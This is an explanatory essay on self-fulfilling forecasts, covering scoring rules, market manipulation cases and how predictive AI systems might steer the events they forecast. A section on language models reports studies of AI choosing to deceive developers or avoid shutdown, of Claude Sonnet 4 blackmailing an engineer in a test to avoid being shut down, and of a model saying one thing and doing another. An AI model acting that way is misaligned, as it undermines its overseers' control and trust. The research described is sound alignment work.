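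No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether a language model rewarded for accurate forecasts learns to steer the events it forecasts. The nearest evidence is Hudson's work with small models in a toy environment. Some of those models had learned to manipulate, and changing their objective removed the behaviour. Experimenters could test the question directly by using simulated readers whose reactions they know. If the readers responded like the coin, a forecaster that allows for its influence and reports honestly would announce 0.75, while one that exploits its influence would announce 0.833.

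### Traders who change the outcome

Human forecasters can recognize an incentive to influence the events they predict. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as a forecast of its probability. A trader can profit by foreseeing the event or by causing it.

Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo analysed this problem in 2009. One of their examples is a company that pays its staff to forecast whether a product will be released successfully. Under the quadratic score, an employee who thinks the chance is 0.3 earns 0.58 on average if she reports honestly. If she can sabotage the product without getting caught, she can report 0 and earn 1.

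Shi and colleagues identified the proper scoring rules that never reward a forecaster for making the organiser worse off. One such rule adds a bonus of 2 to the quadratic score if the release succeeds. The bonus does not depend on the report, so an honest report still maximises the expected score for any given chance of success. If that chance is q, an honest forecaster expects a score of 1 + 2q². The employee expects 1.18 if she leaves the product alone and 1 if she sabotages it.

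This protection requires the organiser to say which outcomes are better, the task that Rubi and Johannes hoped oracles would let people avoid. The organiser also has to remove the temptation for every forecaster who could do damage. Shi and colleagues proved that with n forecasters, the organiser may have to pay on the order of n times as much as it would without the protection. Ordinary prediction markets don't pay bonuses to remove this temptation.

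The simplest recent case happened in public. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reports that users of the betting platforms Kalshi and Polymarket had staked $84,000 on which words people would say during an October 2025 investor call held by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. Brian Armstrong, its chief executive, ended the call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3", which settled some of the bets. There is no sign that he had placed any himself.

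In another case, DL News reported that instruments at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris recorded sudden evening temperature spikes on 6 and 15 April 2026, and that a handful of new Polymarket accounts won large bets on those days. Betting was more than double the usual volume, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim reported in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the French weather agency had filed a complaint about tampering. Nobody had proved tampering at the time. If the agency is right, somebody changed the recorded temperature without changing the weather.

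The best-documented case is a contract on whether bitcoin's price will be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. The contract settles on an average of prices from several exchanges. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement manipulation in prediction markets*, found that after Polymarket launched the contract, bitcoin trading spiked at settlement and the price then sharply reversed. They conclude that traders were pushing the price to win their bets, mostly at the expense of small investors.

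Manipulation can be profitable because a small push decides the bet when bitcoin's price is almost level with where it started, even though the bitcoin market is much larger than the market for the bets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports that in a typical window people traded about 105,000 contracts with a face value of $1 each, while bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest exchange, came to $3.15 million. Unchained put the traders' gains at $8.2 million, while Singapore Management University, where Yu works, said that about $1.28 million had moved from ordinary participants to more sophisticated ones. Dai and colleagues found little manipulation in the equivalent fifteen-minute contracts, where the price has more time to move away from its starting point and a small push is less likely to matter.

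These traders influence events through actions other than forecasting. A trader who has arranged an outcome can forecast it honestly, and the market price may even become more accurate as a result. An oracle can influence events only through its choice of answer. Its influence is therefore limited to what its readers do in response, but nobody can ban the manipulation without also restricting the forecasting.

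A dispute from the 2024 US presidential election is closer to the oracle's position. Polymarket ran a side market that paid out according to the price in its main election market on 6 September. Protos' *Did a Polymarket trader rig election odds for a side bet?* reports users' allegations that wealthy traders moved the main market's price to win a $4 million pot. If the users are right, the traders made money by distorting a forecast, without having to know or change anything about the election.

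### Does careful credit assignment prevent the problem?

Sceptics reply that a trader knows what pays, while a predictor learns only from the feedback its developers provide. Credit assignment is the part of training that links results to the outputs that should get credit for them. If people read a prediction and act on it, and the developer then trains the model on the outcome, the prediction can get credit for its own influence. Developers can prevent this by training only on predictions that nobody read before the outcome was known. A model that exaggerated its forecasts would lose accuracy on those cases. To gain from influence, it would have to identify which forecasts people will read and exaggerate only those, which training never rewards.

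Bengio and colleagues also argue that few of the predictors that training could produce would bring about a complicated harmful outcome by accident, because doing so would take many coordinated errors. This argument is reasonable for elaborate plots, but it does not cover forecasts that can cause harm in a single step, such as a published warning of a bank run.

Keeping influence out of the training data is also difficult. Rubi and Johannes note that people who want an answer will probably ask the same question repeatedly in different words. A developer may hide one answer and train on it, but if people have read the model's answers to similar questions, training rewards the hidden answer for matching an outcome that those other answers helped cause.

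Even a predictor trained on perfectly clean data could work out from general knowledge that published forecasts sometimes fulfil themselves, without ever having seen one of its own do so. Whether it would use that knowledge to raise its score depends on how it chooses its answers, and measuring its error on forecasts that nobody read cannot settle that. Some sceptics find this far-fetched and worry more about AI systems built to act. No experiment has yet shown a forecaster generalising in this way, but the tests that would detect it are also missing.

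Market selection is a more ordinary risk, and careful training by a developer does not remove it. A company can keep all outcomes observed after deployment out of its training data and still lose customers to a rival whose forecasts come true more often because people act on them.

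## When several predictions would each come true, which one does a predictor give?

When several forecasts would each come true, rewarding accuracy does not determine which one a forecaster gives. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system could announce a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run, and each forecast would be accurate once announced. The system's choice depends on how it arrives at its answers.

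### Correcting the forecast round by round

Suppose the newspaper covers many identical banks. It publishes the same forecast for each, then uses the fraction that suffer a run as its next forecast. Each round replaces the forecast p with f(p).

| Round | Forecast, starting from 0.5 | Forecast, starting from 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.446 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.781 |
| 6 | 0.263 | 0.824 |
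| 8 | 0.166 | 0.858 |
| 10 | 0.116 | 0.880 |
| 12 | 0.103 | 0.891 |

Near a fixed point, the slope of f determines how much of an error remains after each round. The slope is 0.4 at 0.1, so a forecast that is 0.01 too high is only about 0.004 too high one round later. Errors shrink more slowly at 0.9, where the slope is 0.64, and grow at 0.6, where it is 1.225. A newspaper that prints exactly 0.6 will be right, but if it prints 0.61, the next forecast is 0.612, and later forecasts climb toward 0.9.

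Mathematicians call the set of starting points that lead to a fixed point its basin of attraction. Here every start below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and every start above it to 0.9. An editor who knows nothing about banks and starts at 0.5 will end up with mostly sound banks, while one who has heard a rumour and starts at 0.65 will end up with mostly ruined ones. Both editors' predictions become accurate, though neither editor chose the outcome.

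### Choosing the forecast with the best score

Suppose the system has access to f, computes all three fixed points, and announces the one with the highest expected score. Under the quadratic rule, a correct forecast of p scores p² + (1 − p)² on average, which is 0.82 at 0.1, 0.52 at 0.6 and 0.82 at 0.9. The system will therefore never announce 0.6, but the rule doesn't favour a 10 per cent chance of a run over a 90 per cent chance.

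A predictor that maximizes its expected score also avoids 0.6 under other strictly proper scoring rules. For any fixed report, the expected score is a linear function of the true probability, so it plots as a straight line. An honest forecaster's score always lies on the highest of these lines, and because the rule is strictly proper, the curve this traces is strictly convex. Since 0.6 lies between 0.1 and 0.9, it therefore scores lower than at least one of them.

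A small change in either fixed point would break the tie between 0.1 and 0.9. If the upper one were at 0.92, a correct forecast there would earn 0.853, and the system would predict the run. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, warns of this tendency to favour predictable outcomes and notes that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. Readers may also act on a forecast they dislike, because a depositor who expects a run is better off withdrawing.

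The newspaper's owners could break the tie with a bonus, as Shi and colleagues did for a successful product release. If the bonus were 0.1 whenever there is no run, a correct forecast of 0.1 would earn 0.91, and a correct forecast of 0.9 would earn 0.83. But Hubinger and colleagues argue that rewarding a system for bringing about chosen outcomes amounts to building an agent instead of a predictor. The bonus also does not keep the system honest, and a system that is free to misreport can usually score higher with a forecast that is not a fixed point.

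### Training that gives no credit for influence

As in performative gradient descent, a change in the forecast affects the expected score in two ways. For the quadratic score, the rate of change is

4(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(4p − 2),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function. The first term is the effect of fitting the outcome better, and the second is the effect of moving it. At a forecast of 0.55 the first term is −0.05 and the second is +0.25. A system that counts both will raise its forecast, and one that counts only the first will lower it.

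Programmers can remove the second term with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat a quantity as fixed when calculating how to adjust a model. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson analyse an oracle of this kind as a game between two parts of one system. One part chooses the forecast p that would score best if the outcome had probability q. The other sets q to f(p), the probability the outcome would have if p were announced. The game is in equilibrium when neither part can do better by changing its own number. This happens exactly when p = q and q = f(p), so the equilibria are the fixed points.

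The oracle's answers are honest in equilibrium, and it does not choose among fixed points by their scores. If a question has only one fixed point and that one is harmless, the oracle is safe to ask. But all three bank forecasts are equilibria, including 0.6, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the oracle will reach. Treutlein and Hudson say that this depends on where the oracle starts and how it searches. They also prove that, under mild conditions on the scoring rule, small adjustments to a nearby forecast converge to a fixed point if the slope of f there is below 1. This includes some self-defeating forecasts for which replacing the forecast with the observed frequency would fail. With a slope of −1.5, that replacement overshoots by more each time, but moving the forecast a fifth of the way towards the observed frequency halves the error in each round.

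Ordinary retraining has an unintended stop-gradient because it takes each observed outcome as given, which is why the coin forecaster stopped at 0.75. Other methods use the same scores and outcomes but also count the forecast's effect on those outcomes. A developer might have the system try various forecasts and reinforce those that scored well, as reinforcement learning does, or keep a running average of the score each forecast earns. Either method favours whichever forecast scores best once its own effects are included. Two companies could therefore both say truthfully that they train a forecaster for accuracy on live events, even if only one of them rewards influence.

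### The Predict-O-Matic dispute

In October 2019, Abram Demski raised the question of whether a system that settles on one self-fulfilling forecast out of several counts as steering the world. He did so in "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a short story about a machine that learns to predict everything and people who worry it will make self-fulfilling prophecies. An engineer in the story remarks that the machine does not separate its answer from the event it expects. The probability of an event given that the machine predicts it is then the same as the probability of the event given that it happens, which is always one.

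Two days later, John Maxwell (2019) replied in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. He called today's learning algorithms "dualists" because they treat data about themselves like any other data. The machine's model of the world might include a device called Predict-O-Matic with a good record, but nothing in the model would identify that device as the machine itself. The machine also could not base its prediction on the answer it was going to give, because it would still be working that answer out.

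Hubinger objected in the comments that training favours simple models. A model that contains both the machinery for making predictions and a separate description of that machinery stores the same information twice. A simpler model would use the machinery both to make predictions and to represent the predictor, and would in effect identify itself with the device it describes. Maxwell answered that a system can find something easy to model without recognising it as itself, but neither of them had experimental evidence.

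Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found that he and Maxwell had been imagining different kinds of training. Maxwell meant training on a fixed record, which the machine's predictions cannot affect. Finnveden meant having the machine predict the future and scoring it on what happened, and he expected this to produce a machine that looks for fixed points. Treutlein and Hudson's analysis suggests that they also needed to distinguish training that gives the machine credit for influencing outcomes from training that does not. Training on live outcomes can lead to a fixed point in either case, so reaching one does not show that the machine was trying to influence anything.

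Vanessa Kosoy offered an example in which a machine comes to favour the more predictable outcome, even though it has no goal of doing so and does not model the effects of its predictions. The machine learns how often two events, A and B, occur, and in each round it predicts one of them at random, in proportion to those frequencies. B always happens when the machine predicts it, while A happens 99 per cent of the time when predicted. Kosoy argued that the machine will end up always predicting B, because predictions of B come true slightly more often.

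The pull toward B can be extremely weak, though. If the machine used only the latest large batch of results, the frequency of A would halve about every 69 rounds. If it weighted all past results equally, as Kosoy's does, the expected frequency after n rounds would shrink only as n^(−0.01), and halving it would take about 10³⁰ times as much data. Over any realistic period, luck in the early rounds would matter far more than B's small advantage.

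In a follow-up, Maxwell conceded part of the case against him and described ways a machine could reach self-fulfilling prophecies without self-awareness. In one, the machine need only believe that some forecaster is always right. Suppose it writes a story about next week in which this forecaster puts the chance of a run at 0.5. Given how depositors react, the chance would then be 0.476, which contradicts the forecaster's perfect record. The machine therefore changes the forecast in the story to 0.476, works out the new reaction, and repeats this until the forecast matches the chance that results from it. These are the same rounds of correction the newspaper went through, but nothing is published. The same can happen if people keep repeating a question and the machine has access to its previous answer, or if two machines without self-awareness are given each other's forecasts.

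Maxwell gave the prize to a commenter called Bunthut, whose example concerns the rule for choosing among fixed points. Suppose the machine has a crude belief that the box on the desk, which is in fact the machine itself, always gives the self-fulfilling answer that leads to the most paper clips. Somebody asks how likely their digital files are to survive for a century. A low figure would make them neglect the files and rely on paper, which needs clips. The machine therefore expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling figure, and since that figure will be correct, the machine gives it. This makes the belief about the box come true, but a belief that the box always gives the most reassuring correct answer would have come true as well.

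*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a purer case of the same problem. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text and adding it to what it has already written. If the model predicts that it is the author of the text, whatever it writes is a correct prediction of what it would write. Hubinger and colleagues expect developers to fix this, because such a model would be useless for almost any purpose. They worry more about a model whose predictions account for their effect on readers, because it could still be useful enough to sell.

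### Telling an accident from a choice

If a newspaper prints a forecast of 0.1 and turns out to be right, it may have drifted there from a low starting forecast, or it may have chosen 0.1 because of the score it would receive. Checking the forecast against events can't show which happened. To find out, researchers would have to train several copies of the system with simulated depositors and vary the conditions.

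The starting forecast is one thing to change. From 0.55, a system that only corrects its errors moves down to 0.1, while a system that climbs towards higher scores and counts its own influence moves up past 0.6, towards a run. The two move in opposite directions from any start between about 0.52 and 0.6. A system that compares all the fixed points before answering would give the same answer from any start.

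The experimenter could also add 0.1 to the score whenever a run happens. Because this bonus is the same for every forecast, it doesn't affect a system that adjusts its forecasts towards observed outcomes, and copies that would have settled at 0.1 still do. A system that chooses among correct forecasts by their expected score will switch to 0.9, which now has an expected score of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for a forecast of 0.1. This seems the better test, since the starting point of a system that has learned from billions of pages of text may be hard to identify.

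Demski still thought the line was blurry. In one comment, he imagined a person who often asks the machine what they will do and tends to do what it predicts. The predictions that work best as suggestions come true most often, so the machine learns to repeat them, and the person's behaviour becomes more and more regular. Together, the person and the machine carry out something like a search for a fixed point, although the learning algorithm itself isn't searching for one. A machine that could predict this process could immediately give the predictions it would end with. The bonus test would classify the machine in Demski's example as harmless, which is correct about its motives, but the person would still have become easier to predict.

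### Language models that predict how AI behaves

LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* extends the idea of a prophecy to unspoken beliefs. For example, a person's belief that they are confident can make them more confident. Something similar may happen in AI assistants. Developers build an assistant from a language model trained to predict text. When the prompt indicates that the next words come from an AI assistant, the model predicts what such an assistant would write, and that prediction becomes the assistant's reply. If the model predicts that AI systems lie in 45 per cent of awkward situations, and nothing else intervenes, the assistant will lie at that rate. Here f(p) = p for every p, so any rate the model predicted would prove accurate. Which rate it predicts depends on what its training text says about AI, and much of that text is science fiction or warnings about dangerous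 machines.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other). The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of dilemmas with two options, one of them "misaligned", such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown.

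| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good behaviour had a large effect, including in situations the added documents did not cover. The evidence that stories of bad behaviour make models worse is weaker. Bad behaviour rose by six points in the situations covered and did not rise elsewhere, and a model picking at random would have scored 50 per cent. The drop from 45 to 31 per cent after filtering is better evidence that ordinary text about AI does some harm.

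All four models then received the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about good behaviour chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one, whereas a simple self-fulfilling prophecy would have made it do worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Their evidence is limited because they trained only one model of each kind, and the models chose between two written options rather than acting.

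Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a related pattern in a system already in use. In a fictional test, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the model's safety training had not covered such situations, so it responded as if the test were the opening of a dramatic story and did what AI characters in such stories do. In a similar test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about Claude's constitution, a statement of how the company wants it to behave, reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment. This material wasn't aimed at the blackmail test, but it did explain why good conduct is good. The model may therefore have learned reasons as well as expectations,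 and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates more cleanly how expectations determine which of several possibilities comes about. The researchers gave two copies of a model different documents about its own values. One set attributed its taste in cheese to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The conversations were consistent with either set of values, much as a bank's books are consistent with three forecasts, and the documents determined which values each copy adopted. The researchers used the same method with documents on self-preservation,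 followed by example conversations, and reduced harmful actions in tests like the blackmail scenario from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another.

A few contrary examples can greatly weaken such expectations. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) about dispatchers who assign ships according to an ethical charter, even when a cheaper crew is available. They then trained it on 8,192 example decisions in which the charter and the profit motive gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, replaced by ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Similarly, in a model trained on documents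 about profit, a few charter examples cut profit-seeking from 92 to 46 per cent.

Expectations learned from text therefore seem to decide the outcome when later training leaves it open, but a little training in another direction can override them. After the 164 examples changed the charter model's behaviour, it could still recite the charter, and in conversation it endorsed the charter about as often as before. Baines and colleagues saw a similar split when they used reinforcement learning instead of example decisions. A model that reasoned in writing before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheaper crew. A developer cannot rely on asking such a model what it will do, because its stated prediction about itself is no longer self-fulfilling.

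## Can a scoring rule make honest prediction the best policy?

The bank invented by Oesterheld and colleagues has three correct forecasts, but a system that maximises its expected quadratic score would publish none of them. It would announce that a run is certain. That announcement makes a run 94.6 per cent likely, because

f(1) = 1 − 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.946.

A forecaster who says the run is certain scores 1 if it happens and −1 if it doesn't, so their expected score is 0.946 − 0.054 = 0.892. The best honest forecasts score only 0.82.

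| Announced probability of a run | Probability once readers have reacted | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.820 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.520 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.820 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

Announcing certainty instead of an honest forecast of 0.9 makes the outcome more predictable, which adds 0.078 to the score. The forecast is then wrong by 5.4 percentage points, which subtracts only 0.006. The logarithmic score also rewards exaggeration, but its penalty for announcing certainty and being wrong is infinite. The best report is therefore about 0.97, which makes a run about 94 per cent likely.

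### Why a small misreport pays

The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed in 2007 that every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, meaning one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. For a yes-or-no event with true probability q, the expected score of a report p is

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where G is the convex function and g is its slope. G(p) is what an honest forecaster expects to earn when the true probability is p. For the quadratic score, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)² and g(p) = 4p − 2.

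The slope g(p) is also the difference between the score if the event happens and the score if it does not. A forecaster who announces 0.9 under the quadratic score gets 0.98 if there is a run and −0.62 if there isn't, a difference of 1.6, which equals 4 × 0.9 − 2. By making the forecast, the forecaster has in effect bet on a run. The bet is harmless in a sealed envelope, but with a published forecast q becomes f(p), and the score changes with the report at the rate

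g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

At a fixed point, f(p) − p is zero, so only f′(p)g(p) remains. A small misreport in one direction therefore raises the expected score, unless the reaction function is flat at that point or the forecaster has no stake in the outcome. If the newspaper announces 0.91 instead of 0.9, the chance of a run rises to about 0.906. This increase adds about 0.01 to the newspaper's expected score, while the inaccuracy subtracts only about 0.00003.

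### No strictly proper rule is safe

Switching rules does not help, because every strictly proper rule fails for some reaction function with a single fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this by starting from a world in which every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p. Since G is strictly convex, any forecast strictly between 0 and 1 scores lower than some other forecast, even though both are correct. The proof then changes f slightly, so that the outcome falls a little short of the forecast and only one forecast is still exactly right. The higher-scoring forecast is now slightly wrong, but if the change is small enough, it still scores higher than the correct one.

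For example, suppose that announcing a forecast p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.9p + 0.06. The only correct forecast is 0.6, which has an expected quadratic score of 0.52. Announcing 1 makes the event 96 per cent likely and has an expected score of 0.92.

Such cases are typical. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider a reaction function f drawn at random from a family of smooth functions, assuming that no particular combination of values and slopes has positive probability. Then, with probability one, no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal. A forecast in that range can be both only if f′(p)g(p) is exactly zero at a fixed point, which would be a coincidence. The theorem excludes forecasts of 0 and 1 because the score can peak at an endpoint without its slope being zero there. For example, if a forecast of 1 made a run certain, that forecast would be honest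 and would earn the maximum score.

### How large the error can be

The same derivative limits how far an optimal report can be from the truth. If f and g are differentiable and G is curved at the report, then

|p − f(p)| ≤ |f′(p)| × |g(p)|/g′(p).

The error is therefore small when people react weakly to the forecast or when the forecaster's stake is small compared with the curvature of G. For the quadratic score, the bound is |f′(p)| × |p − 0.5|, which is at most L/2, where L is the steepest slope of f. The error equals the bound for the coin with a feedback of 0.2, where the optimal report of 0.833 overstates the true probability by 0.2 × 0.333, or 0.067. For the logarithmic score, the bound is at most about 0.22L.

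When L is below 1, f has only one fixed point, and the optimal report under the quadratic score is at most L/(2 − 2L) away from it. This bound becomes useless as L approaches 1, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem. In one of their examples, f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 0.8, and f(p) = 0.8 for any higher forecast. The only correct forecast is 0.8, which earns 0.68 under the quadratic score. Announcing 0 reduces the probability of the event to 2.4 per cent and earns 0.952. Anyone who checked the forecast of 0 against events would find it almost perfectly accurate, even though announcing it made the event nearly 78 percentage points less likely than announcing 0.8 would have.

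Weaker feedback can also cause large errors. If f has a slope of 0.5 and a fixed point at 0.51, the report with the best expected score is 1, even though the true probability after that report is only 0.755. Adding a penalty for extreme forecasts, like the regularisation that stabilises retraining, would make the bound smaller. But the rule would no longer be proper, and it would reward misreporting even when the prediction is kept secret and cannot affect the outcome.

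### Exponential stakes

Since the bound depends on g(p)/g′(p), a designer can look for a rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. If G(p) = e^(Kp)/K, the slope g(p) is e^(Kp) and the ratio is 1/K. The error is then at most L/K, which the designer can make as small as desired by increasing K. If L is below 1, a large enough K also keeps the report as close as desired to the single fixed point.

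The drawback is that the penalties for misreporting become very uneven. The penalty for misreporting by a given amount is e^(K/6) times as large when the true probability is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. If L is 1 and the designer wants errors of at most five percentage points, K must be 20, and the penalty is 28 times as large. For errors of at most one point, K must be 100, and the penalty is about 17 million times as large. An employer could hardly pay an expert on that scale. An AI system trained with such a rule might learn to predict very well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2.

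Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some unevenness of this kind is unavoidable. For a given L, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties for a small misreport must grow at least exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even for true probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4. But their lower bound on this ratio is far below the ratio the exponential rule produces. With L = 1 and a permitted error of one percentage point, the bound is only about 7, so a more practical rule might exist at that accuracy. With a permitted error of a tenth of a point, the bound is about 5 × 10²⁰.

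In the bank example, an exponential rule with K = 20 would lead the newspaper to announce a 95 per cent chance of a run, when the true chance would be about 93 per cent. This is more honest than announcing certainty, but the rule favours the highest of several correct forecasts, so the bank still almost certainly fails.

### More than two outcomes

Exponential rules do not solve the problem when there are three possible outcomes, such as a bank staying sound, suffering a run or getting a government rescue. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any given L, no proper scoring rule can make the error of the optimal report arbitrarily small for every reaction function with slopes up to L.

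Their proof treats the possible forecasts as points in a triangle, with G as the height of the ground above each point. A contour line connects honest forecasts that earn the same expected score, and that score rises fastest when the true probabilities move straight uphill. A report that is wrong only in the direction of the contour therefore lowers the score very little. If people react to such a sideways misreport in a way that moves the true probabilities uphill, the forecaster gains more than it loses. A designer could penalize sideways errors heavily only by making the contours bend sharply. But a contour that encloses a large part of the triangle must have some fairly straight stretches, and people's reactions might fall along one of them.

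The smallest achievable error grows at least in proportion to L when L is small. But for L = 0.2, the proof shows only that an error of about 0.0025 is unavoidable for some reaction function, so a good scoring rule might still keep errors small when influence is weak.

Simulations suggest that errors under the ordinary quadratic score are much larger. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random cases with five outcomes. In each case the true probabilities were a linear function of the reported ones, and a computer searched for the report with the highest expected score. In the 948 cases where the search finished within two minutes, the average distance between the report and the true probabilities was 0.100, about the error of a forecast that overstates one outcome by seven percentage points and understates another by seven. The average distance between the report and the fixed point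 was 0.152.

Half of the reports had an error above 0.076, and a quarter above 0.138. The error correlated with the strength of the influence (0.31) and more strongly with the fixed point's distance from a uniform distribution over the five outcomes (0.41). These figures come from invented worlds in which the forecaster knows exactly how people will react. They show that substantial misreporting can occur without a specially constructed reaction function, but they don't measure how often real forecasters would gain from misreporting.

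### Audits and flat fees

Chan studied whether the threat of an audit could keep a forecaster honest. Let b be the probability of the event before anybody announces a forecast. In his "drift" model the announcement pulls the probability towards itself:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b.

In his "reversion" model, an extreme forecast pushes the probability towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. The further an expert's report is from b, the larger the expected penalty, because larger misreports are easier to detect.

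Chan counts a report as honest if it equals b, and proves that under either model no strictly proper rule makes this the best report, unless b is 0, 0.5 or 1. Raising the penalty does not remove the problem entirely, because the penalty for a very small misreport is smaller still, while the gain from influence is roughly proportional to the misreport. Under the drift model, if the expert's score is minus the squared error and the expected penalty is (k/2)(p − b)², the best report is

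p = b + α(2b − 1)/(k + 2 − 4α),

provided that k is above 4α − 2 and the result lies between 0 and 1. The familiar coin is a case of this model with b = 0.75 and α = 0.2. Without audits the best report is 0.833. With k = 2 it is 0.781, with k = 10 it is 0.759, and with k = 100 it is 0.751.

Audits can therefore make the misreport as small as the auditor is willing to pay for. Choosing one of the better-known scoring rules is less reliable. In Chan's calculations, the quadratic rule kept reports closer to b than the logarithmic rule did under reversion, but under drift no rule was closest for every value of b. An expert exaggerates under the drift model, but under the reversion model understates the probability of the likelier outcome to keep it likely.

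Chan's alternative is to pay the expert a flat fee and rely on the audit alone. The expert then has no stake in the outcome, and any positive penalty makes b the best report. But the auditor needs some idea of b, and an expert on a flat fee has little reason to work out a probability that the auditor cannot check. Chan also says it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

His standard of honesty can also penalise an accurate forecast. Under drift, b is a fixed point, but under reversion it usually is not. If b is 0.9, announcing 0.9 reduces the probability to about 0.64. A forecast of about 0.78 would have matched the resulting probability, but the audit would penalise it. The flat fee rewards experts for saying what would have happened without their forecast, which may be of little use to someone who has to act after reading it.

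### Paying only for accuracy

Another approach is to keep only the part of the quadratic score that penalises inaccuracy, 2(p − f(p))², so that the forecaster's only incentive is to make p match f(p). But whoever pays the forecaster can't calculate this penalty, because they see only whether a run happened, not how likely it was.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, get round this by using several outcomes that follow the same forecast. Suppose that a newspaper publishes one forecast p for two identical banks whose fates are independent once readers have seen it. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a bank that suffers a run and 0 for one that does not. For two banks, their estimate of the squared error reduces to

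(y₁ − p)(y₂ − p).

The average penalty is exactly (f(p) − p)². If the newspaper announces 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 if both banks suffer runs, −0.09 if only one does, and 0.81 if neither does. When the true probability is 0.9, these average to zero. A forecaster minimizes the average penalty by making a correct forecast, if one exists. All three correct forecasts for the bank have an average penalty of zero, while announcing certainty has a positive average penalty.

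The theorems of Oesterheld and colleagues concern rules that score a forecast against a single outcome, so this does not contradict them. The payer doesn't need to know the reaction function. Two outcomes are enough to create the right incentive, although the payments will vary widely. Boeken and colleagues give a similar formula for continuous quantities such as prices. The method does not work for a single election. It also fails if a run at one bank makes a run at the other more likely, because the outcomes are then not independent.

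### Holding the outcome fixed

Oesterheld and colleagues propose keeping the ordinary scoring rule but changing what the forecaster maximises. In their alternatives, the forecaster judges a report while treating the probabilities produced by the announced forecast as fixed. The simplest alternative is to aim for a performatively stable forecast, as training with a stop-gradient does. Under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

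They also prove a result about regret that covers forecasters whose reports never converge. They compare the forecaster with an imagined rival who sees each announced forecast and knows the true probability that results, but not the outcome. The rival's own forecasts influence nobody. The forecaster's regret is how much higher the rival scores on the same events. If the scores do not vary too much and f is continuous over the forecasts in use, average regret falls to zero exactly when average error does.

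For the bank, this reverses the ranking of the forecasts. A newspaper that always announces certainty has a regret of about 0.006 per forecast, because the rival would say 0.946, while one that always announces 0.1 has no regret, despite its lower score. Jagadeesan and colleagues instead compare a report with what other reports would have earned if published. Under their definition, always announcing 0.1 has a regret of 0.072 and always announcing certainty has none. A developer who asks for a system with "no regret" therefore has to specify which definition they mean.

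The rival is also harder to match than the best fixed forecast chosen in hindsight. A newspaper that randomises its forecasts around the threshold that triggers a central bank's rescue can match the best fixed forecast, but not a rival who knows each day whether the rescue will come.

### When the honest answer does harm

A forecaster with no reason to misreport can still ruin the bank by announcing a 0.9 probability that it will fail, and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that one might want more than honesty from a predictor. The retrained hospital model's predictions were honest in the same sense, yet its use led to deaths.

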